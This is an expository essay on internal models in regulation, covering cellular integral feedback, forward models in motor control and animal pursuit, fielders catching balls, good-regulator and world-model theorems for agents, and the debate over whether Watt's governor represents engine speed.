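A cell's behaviour can sometimes show how it is wired. A steadily rising input can produce an output that rises and then falls only if the network contains negative feedback or an incoherent feedforward loop. Sontag's review applies this to the tuberculosis bacterium. In the accepted diagram of one of its stress responses, every route from a regulator to a certain gene was stimulating, and there was no feedback. When researchers withdrew oxygen over three days, the regulator's activity rose throughout but the gene's activity rose and then fell, so the diagram was incomplete.

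Repeated pulses can distinguish the two remaining possibilities. Under mild conditions, a network with no feedback eventually responds with the same period as its input. Researchers gave the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* regular pulses of an odour and recorded from a sensory neuron that adapts to it. The neuron matched the period of the pulses when they came every 39 seconds. When they came every 15 seconds, its response had a longer period than the pulses, which feedforward alone cannot explain. Rewriting the equations in terms of a variable like z does not affect this test, because it leaves the behaviour unchanged. A circuit with feedback may also match the input's period, so a match does not rule out feedback.

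In 2011, Leonidas Bleris, Sontag and colleagues compared the two kinds of circuit directly by varying the number of copies of a gene in cells and measuring how much protein resulted. They measured about 200,000 cells in each condition. When the protein repressed its own gene, strong repression made the output grow roughly as the square root of the copy number, so four times as many copies still gave about twice as much protein. This is the familiar limit of feedback without integral action. When a second molecule made from the same DNA suppressed the output, the amount of protein levelled off and hardly depended on the number of copies.

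### Building an integrator from molecules

Mustafa Khammash and colleagues designed an integral controller that a cell can run, and called it antithetic. It uses two kinds of molecule that disable each other when they meet. The cell makes the first at a constant rate μ, and makes the second in proportion to the output, at a rate θy:

dz₁/dt = μ − ηz₁z₂

dz₂/dt = θy − ηz₁z₂

Each encounter removes one of each, so the encounters do not affect the difference between them:

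d(z₁ − z₂)/dt = μ − θy

The first kind stimulates production of the output. If μ is 10 molecules a minute and θ is 0.5, the system is steady only when y is 20. If y falls to 16, the cell makes 10 molecules of the first kind a minute and 8 of the second, so the surplus z₁ − z₂ grows, at first by 2 a minute, until the output recovers. This surplus is another variable that comes from a change of coordinates, but physically it is the number of molecules without a partner. The circuit also corrects for disturbances anywhere in the process that makes y, which the feedforward circuit could not do.

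In 2019 Khammash's group built this controller in living *E. coli* from two proteins that bind tightly to each other, and showed that it regulated its target in line with the theory. The same year, Deepak Agrawal and colleagues put a similar pair into an extract of *E. coli* that can still make proteins, where they could set the amount of each piece of DNA exactly and take closer measurements. The rate at which the extract made the output protein rose almost linearly with the amount of DNA that set the reference value. The rate changed little when they altered the temperature or the amount of DNA for the output protein.

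Unlike the extract, a growing cell dilutes its contents, so the stored surplus is gradually lost. Suppose each unpaired molecule normally sustains half a molecule of output, and growth dilutes everything by 2 per cent a minute, as in bacteria that double about every 35 minutes. If the two kinds of molecule bind almost instantly, y settles at 18.5. If a disturbance then halves the effect of each unpaired molecule, y falls to 17.2. A perfect integrator would hold y at 20 in both cases.

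Smart and colleagues point out that the antithetic circuit adapts perfectly for any choice of parameters, but whether its response to a series of pulses shrinks steadily depends on those parameters. The internal model determines where the output ends up but has little bearing on the path it takes. That path usually matters to animals that have only a fraction of a second to act.

### Why delay favours prediction

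A fast baseball reaches the batter in about half a second. Human vision takes 100 milliseconds or more to process an image, and in that time the ball travels nearly 4 metres. Muscles add a further delay. A batter who swung at where the ball appeared to be would miss it. Strong corrections based on old information can also make a feedback loop unstable, as in the shower example.

A forward model can compensate for delays in sensory feedback by calculating the effects of recent motor commands and updating the last sensory report. It also lets the nervous system cancel reafference, the sensory input caused by an animal's own movements, as von Holst and Mittelstaedt proposed for the fly. Bin and colleagues stress that the internal model principle does not cover such a model, because it describes the body rather than outside signals and uses copies of commands as input. The evidence for forward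 models therefore has to come from experiments rather than from the principle.

Daniel Wolpert, Zoubin Ghahramani and Michael Jordan published an influential study of internal models in 1995. Participants held the handle of a motorised arm and moved it in the dark until they heard a tone, then indicated where they thought their hand was. The motor helped the movement on some trials and resisted it on others. Participants tended to overestimate how far their hand had moved. This overestimate grew during roughly the first second of movement and then shrank.

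Neither predictions from a person's own commands nor signals from their muscles and joints should produce that rise and fall in error on their own. With predictions alone, the person could not correct an early mistake, so it should persist or grow. Wolpert and colleagues found that a Kalman filter with a slightly inaccurate forward model reproduced both the average errors and their spread in all three conditions. The filter's estimate depends mostly on the prediction at first, and sensory signals correct it later. However, the experiment measured what people reported after they had stopped moving, and a nervous system might use one estimate for reports and another for control.

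Biren Mehta and Stefan Schaal (2002) studied control itself by asking people to balance a virtual pole with a handle and hiding the pole for about 500 milliseconds at a time. Participants kept the pole up, and they could not have memorised the movements, because a balanced pole never falls the same way twice. By Stein's formula, the lean of a one-metre stick can grow almost fivefold in half a second if the hand stays still. A skilled person might recover from a lean that grew from one degree to five, so keeping the pole up while it was hidden does not by itself prove that participants predicted its motion.

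Their case rests more on a comparison of possible controllers, including one that made no allowance for delay, one that used a stored series of past observations, a Smith predictor, and a forward model combined with a Kalman filter. Most of these did not fit the observed behaviour, which favoured a forward model that processes the sensory signals before the controller uses them. A Smith predictor was unlikely from the start because a balanced pole is an unstable plant.

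Jessica Brooks and colleagues (2015) recorded neurons in the cerebellum of monkeys that responded when a motor turned the animal's head but not when the monkey turned it. When the motor added a push to a voluntary turn, the neurons responded only to the push. When it added the same push to every voluntary turn, their response gradually faded to nothing. The monkeys had apparently learned to expect the push as a consequence of turning, and the neurons signalled only unexpected motion. A reflex that merely switched off during movement would not produce this pattern. It remains unclear whether the cerebellum calculates the prediction or receives it from elsewhere.

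### Dragonflies

A dragonfly can catch its prey within about 150 milliseconds, although its visual system needs at least 20 milliseconds to process an image. Biologists long thought it might do this by following a simple rule: steer to keep the prey's image still on its eye. When two objects moving at steady speeds are on course to collide, the direction from one to the other stays constant as the distance shrinks. A dragonfly following the rule would therefore reach its prey without predicting where the two would meet.

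In 2015, Matteo Mischiati and colleagues tracked a dragonfly's head and body separately as it chased either live prey or a bead that a computer moved at constant speed. The head turned continuously to keep the bead's image in one small region of the eye. Its rotation almost perfectly cancelled both the turning of the dragonfly's body and the steady motion of the bead.

The timing is evidence against a simple reflex. If the body turns at 500 degrees a second and the head responds to the resulting change in the image after 20 milliseconds, the head will lag by 10 degrees. If the head shows almost no lag, something other than the image must be guiding it, and a copy of the command to turn would be enough. Mischiati and colleagues concluded that prediction directs most of the steering, and that vision takes over when the prey does something unexpected.

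The models could be very simple. To compensate for the bead's motion, a dragonfly needs only to assume that the bead will keep moving as it has been. To compensate for its own turn, it may need no more than a fixed conversion from wing commands to body rotation. Bin and colleagues, who include Mischiati, make the same qualification. They also mention crickets, which use copies of their singing commands to reduce their own hearing while they sing and don't need to predict what the song will sound like to do so.

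### Catching a ball without predicting where it lands

In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman showed that a fielder can run to catch a high ball without forecasting where it will come down. Let θ be the angle at which the fielder looks up at the ball. The tangent of θ is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder.

Suppose someone hits a ball straight towards the fielder at 20 metres a second horizontally and 20 vertically. With gravity rounded to 10 and no air resistance, it lands after 4 seconds, 80 metres away. For a fielder standing at that spot,

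tan θ = (20t − 5t²) / (80 − 20t) = t/4

so the tangent rises by 0.25 every second, at a perfectly steady rate. A fielder who stands 20 metres too deep sees it reach 0.19, 0.33 and 0.38 in the first three seconds, slowing down as it goes. One who stands 20 metres too close sees it reach 0.38 after one second and 1 after two, speeding up as the ball prepares to pass overhead. The rule is therefore to run forwards if the tangent's rise is slowing, backwards if it is quickening, and otherwise to carry on. The deep fielder who runs in at 5 metres a second sees a steady rise of 0.2 a second, and arrives with the ball.

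The rule works even when the ball does not follow a parabola, for example because the wind has slowed it. The tangent is the ball's height above the fielder's eye divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder. As the ball comes down to eye level, that height falls to zero, so the tangent can stay positive only if the distance shrinks to zero too. A fielder who can run fast enough to keep the tangent rising steadily to the end will therefore be where the ball is. This is negative feedback on a quantity the fielder sees, and it fits Powers's description of behaviour as the control of perception.

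The rule and a forecast often lead to similar running paths, so a successful catch does not show which one the fielder used. In the 1990s Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes filmed skilled fielders and found that they ran at speeds that kept the acceleration of the tangent close to zero. The fielders generally did not run to the landing place and wait there, although someone who knew where the ball would land could have done so.

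A stronger test is to change the ball's flight while the fielder is trying to catch it. Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren (2009) had people walk about in a headset to catch virtual balls, and altered the balls' vertical motion in mid-flight. A fielder who has predicted the landing point from the usual physics should respond differently from one who is cancelling the acceleration of the tangent of the ball's elevation angle. The participants' movements matched the cancellation theory. They did not match a third theory, that fielders keep the ball's image moving along a straight line.

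Researchers can test for an internal model by hiding a moving target, because a model can keep running without the image, while a rule that works only on the present image cannot. In cats reaching for a moving target, Nadia Cerminara and colleagues (2009) found neurons in the cerebellum whose altered activity continued while the target was invisible for 200 to 300 milliseconds. The activity did not seem to reflect movements of the limb or the eyes. This suggests a prediction of the target's motion, though it could also be a memory that the target was moving.

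Internal models should also produce errors in a particular direction when they assume the wrong physics. Astronauts in orbit continue to act as if objects will accelerate downwards. Myrka Zago and colleagues found a similar effect on the ground. They showed people a target that descended a screen at constant speed, as if without gravity, and asked them to intercept a real ball that dropped from behind the bottom of the screen. Even after many attempts, people timed their movements partly as if the target were accelerating. When they only had to click a mouse, with no real ball, they learned the constant speed well. A single fixed visual rule for timing would not obviously explain this difference between the two tasks.

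These results are compatible because they concern different tasks. A batter has half a second, about five times the minimum visual delay, while a fielder chasing a ball that stays in the air for 4 seconds has about forty times that delay to watch and correct. Boris Belousov and colleagues (2016) calculated the best way to catch a ball for a simulated player with noisy, delayed vision and a full model of the ball's flight. With plenty of time to watch, the player moved so that the tangent rose steadily, much as Chapman's rule prescribes. With less time or a longer delay, the player relied on prediction instead. A steadily rising tangent is therefore to be expected both from a fielder with no model of the ball and from one with a good model and enough time to keep watching.

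## When a controller can be said to have a model

Theorists have given at least three exact meanings to the claim that a controller has a model. It can mean that the controller's states follow one another in the same pattern as the world's. It can mean that an observer can read each of the controller's states as a belief about the world, and that these beliefs change as careful reasoning would require. Or it can mean that someone could work out how the world behaves from the controller's choices alone. A device can have a model in one sense but not another. For example, the states of an on/off thermostat do not usually follow the pattern of the weather, but an observer can read them as consistent beliefs.

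### Mirroring

The internal model principle concerns how a controller mirrors the exosystem. In Wonham's version, which uses sets and functions, the exosystem, the controller and the plant each have a set of possible states. A state of the whole system combines one state from each, and a function gives the next state from the present one.

The disturbance from an earlier example, which alternates between 3 and −3, fits this description. The deviation is again e = d + u, the disturbance plus the correction. Let the controller follow the rule

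next u = e − u

If the disturbance d starts at 3 and the correction u at 0, the first deviation is 3. The next correction is therefore 3, and the disturbance is now −3, so the deviation is zero. From then on the rule reduces to "next u = −u". The correction changes sign at every step, as the disturbance does, so u stays equal to −d.

Wonham assumes perfect regulation and three other conditions. From any starting point, the whole system must end up in a set of states that match the exosystem's states one to one. While the error is zero, the controller's next state must depend only on its present state. And someone who watched the controller for long enough must be able to tell any two exosystem states apart.

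As in the linear case, the controller must then contain a copy of the exosystem. The last condition ensures that the copy is complete. If two exosystem states corresponded to the same controller state, the controller would behave identically from then on in both cases, because it runs by itself. An observer watching the controller could then never tell the two exosystem states apart, which contradicts the last condition.

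To argue from robustness to feedback, Wonham supposes that parameter changes could put the exosystem and the plant into any of their states while the controller stays in the same one. If the controller's next state is also the same in every case, that state cannot depend on the plant's state. However, his equations let a change in the plant affect only the plant's own states. The integrator described earlier does not fit this, since its stored value rose from 2.5 to 5 when the actuator weakened. This version of the robustness argument therefore seems to leave out a standard case.

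### Two strong assumptions

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, rebuilt the set-based argument and questioned two of its assumptions. One is that the controller runs without input once the system is on target. Many controllers still need input then. If the target is a range and noise keeps disturbing the plant, the controller has to keep reacting to hold the plant within that range. Sahai and Mitter's controller, which holds x between −2 and 2, uses a new measurement at every step even though x never leaves that range.

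The other assumption is that the environment's state determines the state of the whole system. Baltieri and colleagues find this hard to justify in practice. Suppose someone gives the alternating controller a light that is on at every other step. Depending on when they first switched it on, the light may be lit when the disturbance is 3 or when it is −3, so the disturbance no longer determines the controller's full state. A more serious example is the homeostat, where several combinations of settings can suit the same surroundings.

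Without this second assumption, the controller need not model the environment, but it still models the full system of environment, plant and controller. Baltieri and colleagues define a model as a mapping from the states of the modelled system to the states of the modelling system. When neither system has inputs, the mapping must meet two conditions. It must reach every state of the modelling system, and moving the modelled system forward one step and then applying the mapping must give the same result as applying the mapping and then moving the modelling system forward one step. Here the mapping discards the states of the environment and the plant and keeps the controller's. It meets the second condition because the controller is running by itself.

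Baltieri and colleagues consider this the stronger theorem because it needs fewer assumptions, but it reveals less about the environment. By the same reasoning, any part of a machine that runs by itself is a model of the whole machine. A wall clock is a model of the clock and the room together, although it does not show the room's temperature. Baltieri and colleagues call a model trivial when the two parts do not affect each other, as with the clock and the room. The proof uses successful regulation only to pick out the states in which the controller runs without input. The mapping is part of an outside observer's description of the system, so it need not correspond to any mechanism inside the controller.

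An observer can also reverse the mapping and list the world states that go with each controller state. In the alternating example, u = 3 goes only with d = −3. A list with several entries resembles a belief that rules out some possibilities and assigns no probabilities to the rest. Baltieri and colleagues proved that these lists change consistently over time, in a simplified version of what a Kalman filter does. This filtering is unusual because observations never alter the beliefs. The beliefs that go with different controller states also never overlap.

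### Beliefs that update consistently

Virgo and colleagues found a way to attribute beliefs without either of these assumptions. In their setting, an agent's state determines its action. The environment then changes state and produces a sensor reading, which, together with the agent's current state, determines the agent's next state. The agent counts as a good regulator if there is a nonempty set of joint states (pairs of an agent state and an environment state) that the system never leaves and in which every pair is acceptable.

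A thermostat can illustrate this. Suppose the room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one when it is off. The sensor reports "cold" at 19 degrees or below, "warm" at 21 or above, and "fine" at 20. The thermostat turns the heater on after "cold", turns it off after "warm", and otherwise leaves it alone. If any temperature from 19 to 21 is acceptable, the system can go round these four joint states for ever:

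| Heater now | Room now | Room next | Reading | Heater next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | 19 | 20 | fine | on |
| on | 20 | 21 | warm | off |
| off | 21 | 20 | fine | off |
| off | 20 | 19 | cold | on |

An observer finds the beliefs by collecting the temperatures that occur with each state of the heater. "On" then stands for the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and "off" for the belief that it is at 20 or 21.

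These beliefs stay consistent with what can be inferred from each reading. If the heater is on and the room is at 19 or 20, it will next be at 20 or 21. If the reading is then "warm", the room must be at 21. The thermostat turns the heater off, and the belief that goes with "off" includes 21. If the reading is "fine", the room must be at exactly 20, but the heater stays on, so the thermostat's belief is the vaguer "19 or 20". Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget information in this way, as long as its belief never rules out something that could still be true.

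The general proof follows the same lines. If the system never leaves the set, whatever state the environment reaches next is paired in the set with the agent's next state, so the new belief includes it. Conversely, if the beliefs always update consistently, the system never leaves the set. Every pair in the set is acceptable, so an agent with these beliefs always believes its goal is being met.

This covers every good regulator, including the unnecessarily complex ones that Conant and Ashby had to exclude, and agents that see only part of their environment. But the theorem is close to a restatement of its premise. Virgo and colleagues describe the beliefs as the set of joint states "in disguise". The thermostat has a switch with two positions, and the observer's description supplies the temperatures and the rule that the heater adds a degree. If the same thermostat also regulates a different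 room, the theorem gives it a model of that room as well.

The observer has to choose which part of the world to treat as the agent, what the agent is trying to do, and which set of joint states to use. For example, if temperatures from 18 to 22 are acceptable, an observer could keep the four pairs in the table or use a larger set, in which "on" means 18 to 21 and "off" means 19 to 22. Both readings are consistent, and nothing in the thermostat settles which one is right. Some sets are inconsistent, however. If "on" and "off" both meant 20 or 21, a room at 21 with the heater on would warm to 22, a temperature that this interpretation rules out.

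A doorstop shows how little the theorem can require. It has only one state and no sensors, yet it keeps a door within a range of positions. Under the theorem, it counts as believing that the door is somewhere in that range, and this belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial, because the belief does not depend on anything that happens in the doorstop. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with the evidence. They also reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model.

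Virgo and colleagues leave open how to measure the difference between the thermostat and the doorstop, but mutual information is a rough measure. Over the thermostat's four-step cycle, the room's temperature has an entropy of 1.5 bits. Knowing the heater's position reduces this to 1 bit, so the position carries half a bit of information about the temperature. The doorstop has only one state, so its state carries no information about the door.

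Friston's free energy principle makes the related claim that an organism that persists behaves as if it were minimising variational free energy, a quantity that is high when the organism's model makes its sensory input improbable. The organism can reduce this quantity by revising its estimates of what is causing the input or by acting to change the input. Friston has written that an agent is a model of its world, rather than having one. Some versions of the theory include a "synchronisation map", which links an organism's internal states to states of its surroundings. This map arises from a long-run steady state, much as the beliefs in the theorem of Virgo and colleagues arise from a set that the system never leaves. Their work began partly as an attempt to remove approximations and technical assumptions from one of Friston's papers, but they do not know whether the two results are precisely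 related, so for now their proof does not support the free energy principle. Even an exact link might add little support, because the models could be as trivial as the doorstop's.

### Extracting a model from choices

A thermostat with one goal reveals little about its room, because the same behaviour would suit many rooms. An agent that can pursue many goals may reveal much more about its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is competent at enough multi-step goals, one can work out from its choices how its environment behaves, to within a known error.

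The proof gives the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a robot has a sticky door that opens with probability 0.3 at each push. The robot first steps either left or right, then pushes the door ten times, closing it whenever it opens. It succeeds if it stepped left and the door opens at most k times, or if it stepped right and the door opens more than k times.

In ten pushes, the chance of at most two openings is 0.38, and the chance of at most three is 0.65. A perfect robot therefore steps right when k is 0, 1 or 2, and left when k is 3 or more. Someone who did not know the door's probability of opening could infer from this switch that it was between about 0.26 and 0.36. With 100 pushes the robot would switch at 30, which narrows the range to between 0.296 and 0.306. A less competent robot's switch gives a less precise estimate. If the robot only has to succeed half as often as the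 best possible robot, it could switch at 2, 3 or 4 in the ten-push version.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities never change. The agent sees the environment's full state, has at least two actions and does not choose at random. Its goals consist of up to n sub-goals in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ measures how far it falls short. If P is the true probability that an action in one state leads to a particular next state, anyone who can query the agent's choices can calculate an estimate whose error is at most

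√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

In the robot example, 100 pushes require 201 sub-goals, one for the first step and two for each push and its outcome. With P = 0.3, the error is at most 0.046 for a perfect agent and 0.145 for one that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could. With 10,000 pushes, the second bound falls to about 0.015. Even an agent that usually fails must therefore encode the probabilities accurately if it maintains its performance on long enough goals. But it can miss rare events. If the door opened once in a thousand pushes, the best bet would always be "at most k", as if the door never opened.

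Richens and colleagues call this estimate a world model. It goes further than what the other theorems provide because it includes the effects of the agent's own actions, so someone could use it to plan. But the proof shows only that the agent's choices across all these goals determine the model, and an enormous printed list of goals and correct actions would also satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not show whether the agent uses a model to plan, or what the agent knows.

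The result also depends on which goals the agent is good at. The goals in the proof are bets on how often something will happen, so an agent that is good at them must be good at comparing probabilities. A robot that is excellent at fetching and carrying might not be good at this. The proof does not require competence at every possible goal, since n of these either-or goals are enough to estimate one probability.

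### Agents with only immediate goals

The theorem has an exception. An agent that only ever has to reach a goal at the very next step can be perfect without encoding any of the probabilities. If pushing a door opens it more often than pulling, pushing is the best action whether the chances are 90 and 60 per cent or 3 and 2 per cent, so the agent's choice reveals only which action is better. To prove that such choices do not guarantee any useful limits on the individual probabilities, Richens and colleagues considered an environment in which every action has the same effects, so all choices are equally good whatever the probabilities are.

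Repeated attempts matter because they let the agent's choices depend on how large a probability is. In Wentworth's version of the good regulator theorem, the changing price of electricity had the same effect on the controller that protected the water pipes, even though that controller made only one decision a night. Long goals are therefore only one way to force an agent to encode probabilities.

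### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified extraction method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the extracted probabilities was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. Increasing the depth from 10 to 600 reduced the average error from 0.066 to 0.031 for the most experienced agents, but only from 0.171 to 0.155 for the least experienced, probably because even accurate extraction from a badly informed agent gives wrong probabilities.

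All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The extraction still worked well on average, which suggests that the method can tolerate uneven competence. Recovering a model from choices alone is an achievement, but these agents had been built to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment therefore does not test whether an agent built without a model would end up with one.

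### Later versions of the theorem

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) places this work in a line of results that starts with Conant and Ashby and includes a 2024 theorem by Richens and Everitt. Their theorem concerns changes to the environment rather than changes of goal, and shows that an agent that performs well across many such changes must have learned an approximate causal model. This is stronger knowledge than transition probabilities. If rain and wet pavements always appear in the same time step, transition probabilities show how often they occur together but not which one causes the other. An agent can pursue any goal in that environment without knowing which is the cause, but it may go wrong if someone starts hosing down the pavements.

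Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the 2025 theorem to agents that choose at random. These agents must also encode the probabilities if δ is below one half. Above that limit, an agent could toss a coin in every case to decide whether to step left or right. It would always achieve at least half the best possible success rate, and an observer could learn nothing about the door from its choices.

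Cifuentes also showed that simpler goals are enough. The robot chooses whether to bet on one push opening the door or on s pushes in a row failing to open it. If each push has a 0.3 chance of opening the door, three failures in a row have a chance of 0.34 and four have a chance of 0.24. A perfect robot therefore bets on three failures but not on four. These two choices alone show that the chance of a push opening the door is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

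The extension to agents that cannot see the full state of their environment is less convincing. Cifuentes proves it for goals that refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve a goal without noticing. If all states look the same to the agent, its best strategy for these goals is to make one informed choice and then move at random. Cifuentes calls the result "somewhat counterintuitive" and points out that it fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes. An agent that sees nothing can achieve such goals perfectly without knowing anything about the underlying environment. The result might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly, since random movement can take a very long time.

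Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, questioned whether any realistic agent has the uniform competence that the theorem requires. They proved that if an imperfect agent chooses its actions using only the current state and goal, then for any δ below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very long one, at which it does worse than δ allows. This result is consistent with the 2025 theorem, which requires the limit to hold only up to a chosen depth and allows agents to remember what has happened, as many long goals require, if only for counting.

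Lu and colleagues propose checking an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. An agent that shops online may need to be right about what happens when it logs in and pays, but it can be quite wrong about pages it never visits. If its failure rate δ on the goals that test one transition is below one half, the error for that transition is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

With P = 0.3, n = 100 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 0.017. About 0.012 of that comes from the second term, which does not shrink as n grows. The method is also limited in practice, because the algorithm that issues the certificate takes the true probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are compatible with it. It can therefore confirm that an agent is right about a transition only if someone has already measured that transition's probability.

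### Shared information

Ruffini uses a looser definition. Let K(W) be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces W, a complete description of the world. A regulator R contains a model of W if having R makes the shortest description of W shorter. The amount saved is

M = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R)

where K(W,R) is the length of the shortest program that produces both. Nothing in the regulator has to mirror the world. An on/off thermostat has no integrator, and so no internal model of a constant disturbance in the control-theory sense. Ruffini argues that its design still reflects a few facts about houses, such as that heating raises the temperature and that rooms change slowly, so it has a very compressed model.

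His main theorem, which limits the probability of each pairing of world and regulator, can now be stated exactly. Let Δ be the number of bits by which switching the regulator on shortens the shortest description of a record of the system's output. Then, given the record with the regulator on, the probability of any particular pairing of world and regulator is at most

C × 2^(M − Δ)

where C is a constant. The calculation starts by giving every program a prior probability that halves with each extra bit of length. A pairing that needs a long program is therefore improbable. The world's own program must be at least about as long as the description of the unregulated record, because it could generate that record. A pairing can then have a short joint program only if the two parts share a lot of information.

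Suppose the record takes 1,000 bits to describe with the regulator off and 100 with it on. A pairing in which the regulator and its world share no information then has a probability of at most C × 2⁻⁹⁰⁰. Ruffini concludes that regulators that share little information with their worlds are, taken together, exponentially unlikely. The earlier objection about many systems that all stop at the same constant signal counts against this conclusion. If each system would otherwise produce a different string of 1,000 bits, each has a probability of roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, so their combined probability does not shrink as the strings get longer.

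The theorem can be used to compare two particular explanations of the same record. If the world's program is the same length in both explanations, and so is the regulator's, each extra bit of information shared between world and regulator doubles the odds in favour of the explanation that has it.

Applying the theorem to a real device is also difficult, because no program can calculate K for every string. Ruffini suggests using ordinary compression software instead, which gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest description. The difference between two upper limits may be larger or smaller than the true Δ. An engineer who compressed a thermostat's temperature records would therefore get a rough idea of how well the thermostat regulates, but not a reliable value of Δ to use in the theorem.

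## Whether simple regulators represent anything

Philosophers of mind usually ask whether a system has representations, internal states that stand for something else. A representation can be much simpler than a model, as when the needle on a pressure gauge represents the pressure in a boiler without showing how the boiler works. Much of the argument about whether simple regulators have even representations this simple concerns the centrifugal governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines.

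### From engine speed to steam valve

A steam engine that drives several looms slows down when someone connects another loom, and speeds up when the boiler pressure rises. Watt's governor reduces both effects. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each ending in a heavy ball. The faster the spindle turns, the further the balls swing outwards and upwards. A linkage connects the arms to the valve in the steam pipe, so that rising arms close the valve and falling arms open it.

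Let θ be the angle between the arms and the vertical, L their length, ω the spindle's speed in radians per second and g the acceleration of gravity. At a steady speed and with light arms, the formula in CodeCogs' *Centifugal and Inertia Engine Governors* reduces to

cos θ = g / (Lω²)

Arms 40 centimetres long hang at 40 degrees from the vertical when the spindle turns at 54 revolutions a minute, at 52 degrees when it turns at 60, and at 59 degrees when it turns at 66. They hang straight down at any speed below about 47 revolutions a minute.

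When the speed changes, the arms need time to catch up. They obey

d²θ/dt² = ω² sin θ cos θ − (g/L) sin θ − r dθ/dt

where r measures friction. If the speed jumped from 60 to 66, the arms would still be at 52 degrees at that moment and would take at least a quarter of a second to reach 59. The valve would start closing in the meantime, which would reduce the steam and so change ω again.

Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, points out that the governor doesn't keep the engine's speed constant, although people often say it does. An extra loom needs more steam, so the valve has to stay further open. For that the arms must stay lower, which happens only if the engine runs a little slower than before. This is the same lasting error as in the heated room without integral action. Weinberger therefore prefers to describe the governor as matching the supply of steam to the demand.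 He adds that holding the speed fixed from outside would stop the governor from working, because the extra load affects the valve only by slowing the engine.

### Van Gelder's argument

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to question the view that thinking is computation. William Bechtel quotes van Gelder's argument at length and answers it in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998).

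Van Gelder first imagined a computational governor that would measure the engine's speed and compare it with the desired speed. If they differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate the change in pressure required, calculate how far to move the valve, move it, and start again. Watt's governor does the same job without these calculations or any sequence of steps. Van Gelder thought that computation, representation and step-by-step operation usually go together, so a device that neither computes nor works in steps probably has no representations either.

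Van Gelder denied that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed, though it is the obvious candidate for a representation. He accepted that a representation is a state that "stands in for some further state of affairs" and so helps a system to behave appropriately. But standard explanations of the governor never mention representations, so he thought the idea added nothing. A correlation between angle and speed would not be enough to make the angle a representation, and because the arms lag, the two correlate poorly unless the speed is steady.

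His main reason was that angle and speed are coupled. Each is "at all times both determined by, and determining" the other. He thought this relationship was too subtle to describe as one thing standing in for another, and that the equations of a dynamical system describe it better. On this view, cognition might also consist of continuous coupling between brain, body and surroundings.

The governor shows that a machine can regulate without computing in van Gelder's sense, but such a machine may still have representations. A mercury thermometer also computes nothing, yet its reading represents the temperature to anyone who looks at it. The argument that the governor has no representations therefore depends on whether coupling excludes representation.

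### Bechtel's reply

For Bechtel, representation involves what is represented, a state that carries information about it, and a user of that information. In the governor these are the flywheel's speed, the arm angle and the valve. The flywheel's speed cannot open or close the valve by itself, so Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form that the linkage could use. Bechtel argued that understanding why the governor works requires grasping this, whether or not the explanation contains the word "representation".

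He agreed that correlation is not enough for representation, but thought the valve's use of the angle supplied what was missing. He did not see the lag as a problem, because a representation can be inaccurate. He cited the philosopher Ruth Millikan's view that a state can represent something it never correlates with. On that view, an alarm designed to detect radiation leaks would still represent leaks even if every alarm it gave was false.

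Bechtel also saw no reason why a state could not stand in for something it helps to change. A car's speedometer supports his view. The speed moves the needle, and a driver who sees the needle too high slows down, so needle and speed affect each other. Yet nobody concludes from this that the needle fails to represent the speed. A blogger who had long liked van Gelder's argument admitted in *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015) that Bechtel might have won them over on one point.

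### Whether every useful link represents

Bechtel's conditions may be too easy to meet. When a cyclist squeezes the brake lever, the tension in the cable depends on how hard they squeeze. The brake responds to that tension, and the designer put the cable there for this purpose. Under Bechtel's conditions, the tension would therefore represent the squeeze. In the governor, the spindle's speed would likewise represent the flywheel's speed to the arms.

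The conditions exclude some things, such as the engine's hum, which rises with the engine's speed but which no part of the governor uses. But they admit almost any part whose purpose is to pass an influence from one place to another, including the brake cable. The cable differs from the governor's arms in that it delivers the force that does the work, while the arms only control a flow of steam. If that difference excluded the cable, a power-assisted brake would contain a representation and an ordinary brake would not, although people use both in the same way.

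Bechtel seems willing to accept a very broad notion of representation. He describes ADP, a molecule that cells produce when they use stored energy, as carrying the information that fermentation should continue because the cell needs more energy. He also concedes that the governor is not a particularly interesting representational system. His reply defeats van Gelder's claim that coupling excludes representation, but it leaves "representation" meaning little more than a link that has a function.

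### Three stricter tests

The literature contains three conditions that could separate representations from other useful links:

- Error: the state can be wrong about its object. This requires a standard of correctness, such as the job for which a designer or natural selection put the state there.
- Use: another part relies on the state because of the information it carries about the object. A part that merely happens to react to the state does not count.
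- Absence: the state can go on guiding behaviour when its object is missing or the system has lost contact with it. The philosopher John Haugeland emphasised this condition in 1991.

Bechtel's account already includes conditions on error and use, and the governor can meet both. Suppose a belt drives the spindle and the belt breaks. The arms fall to the position for a slow engine, the valve opens, and the engine races. The arms then misrepresent the speed, but only if Watt's purpose sets the standard for error. The governor also meets the use condition, because Watt connected the valve to the arms for the reason that their angle depends on speed. But it fails the absence test, because its arms keep no trace of the speed once the spindle stops.

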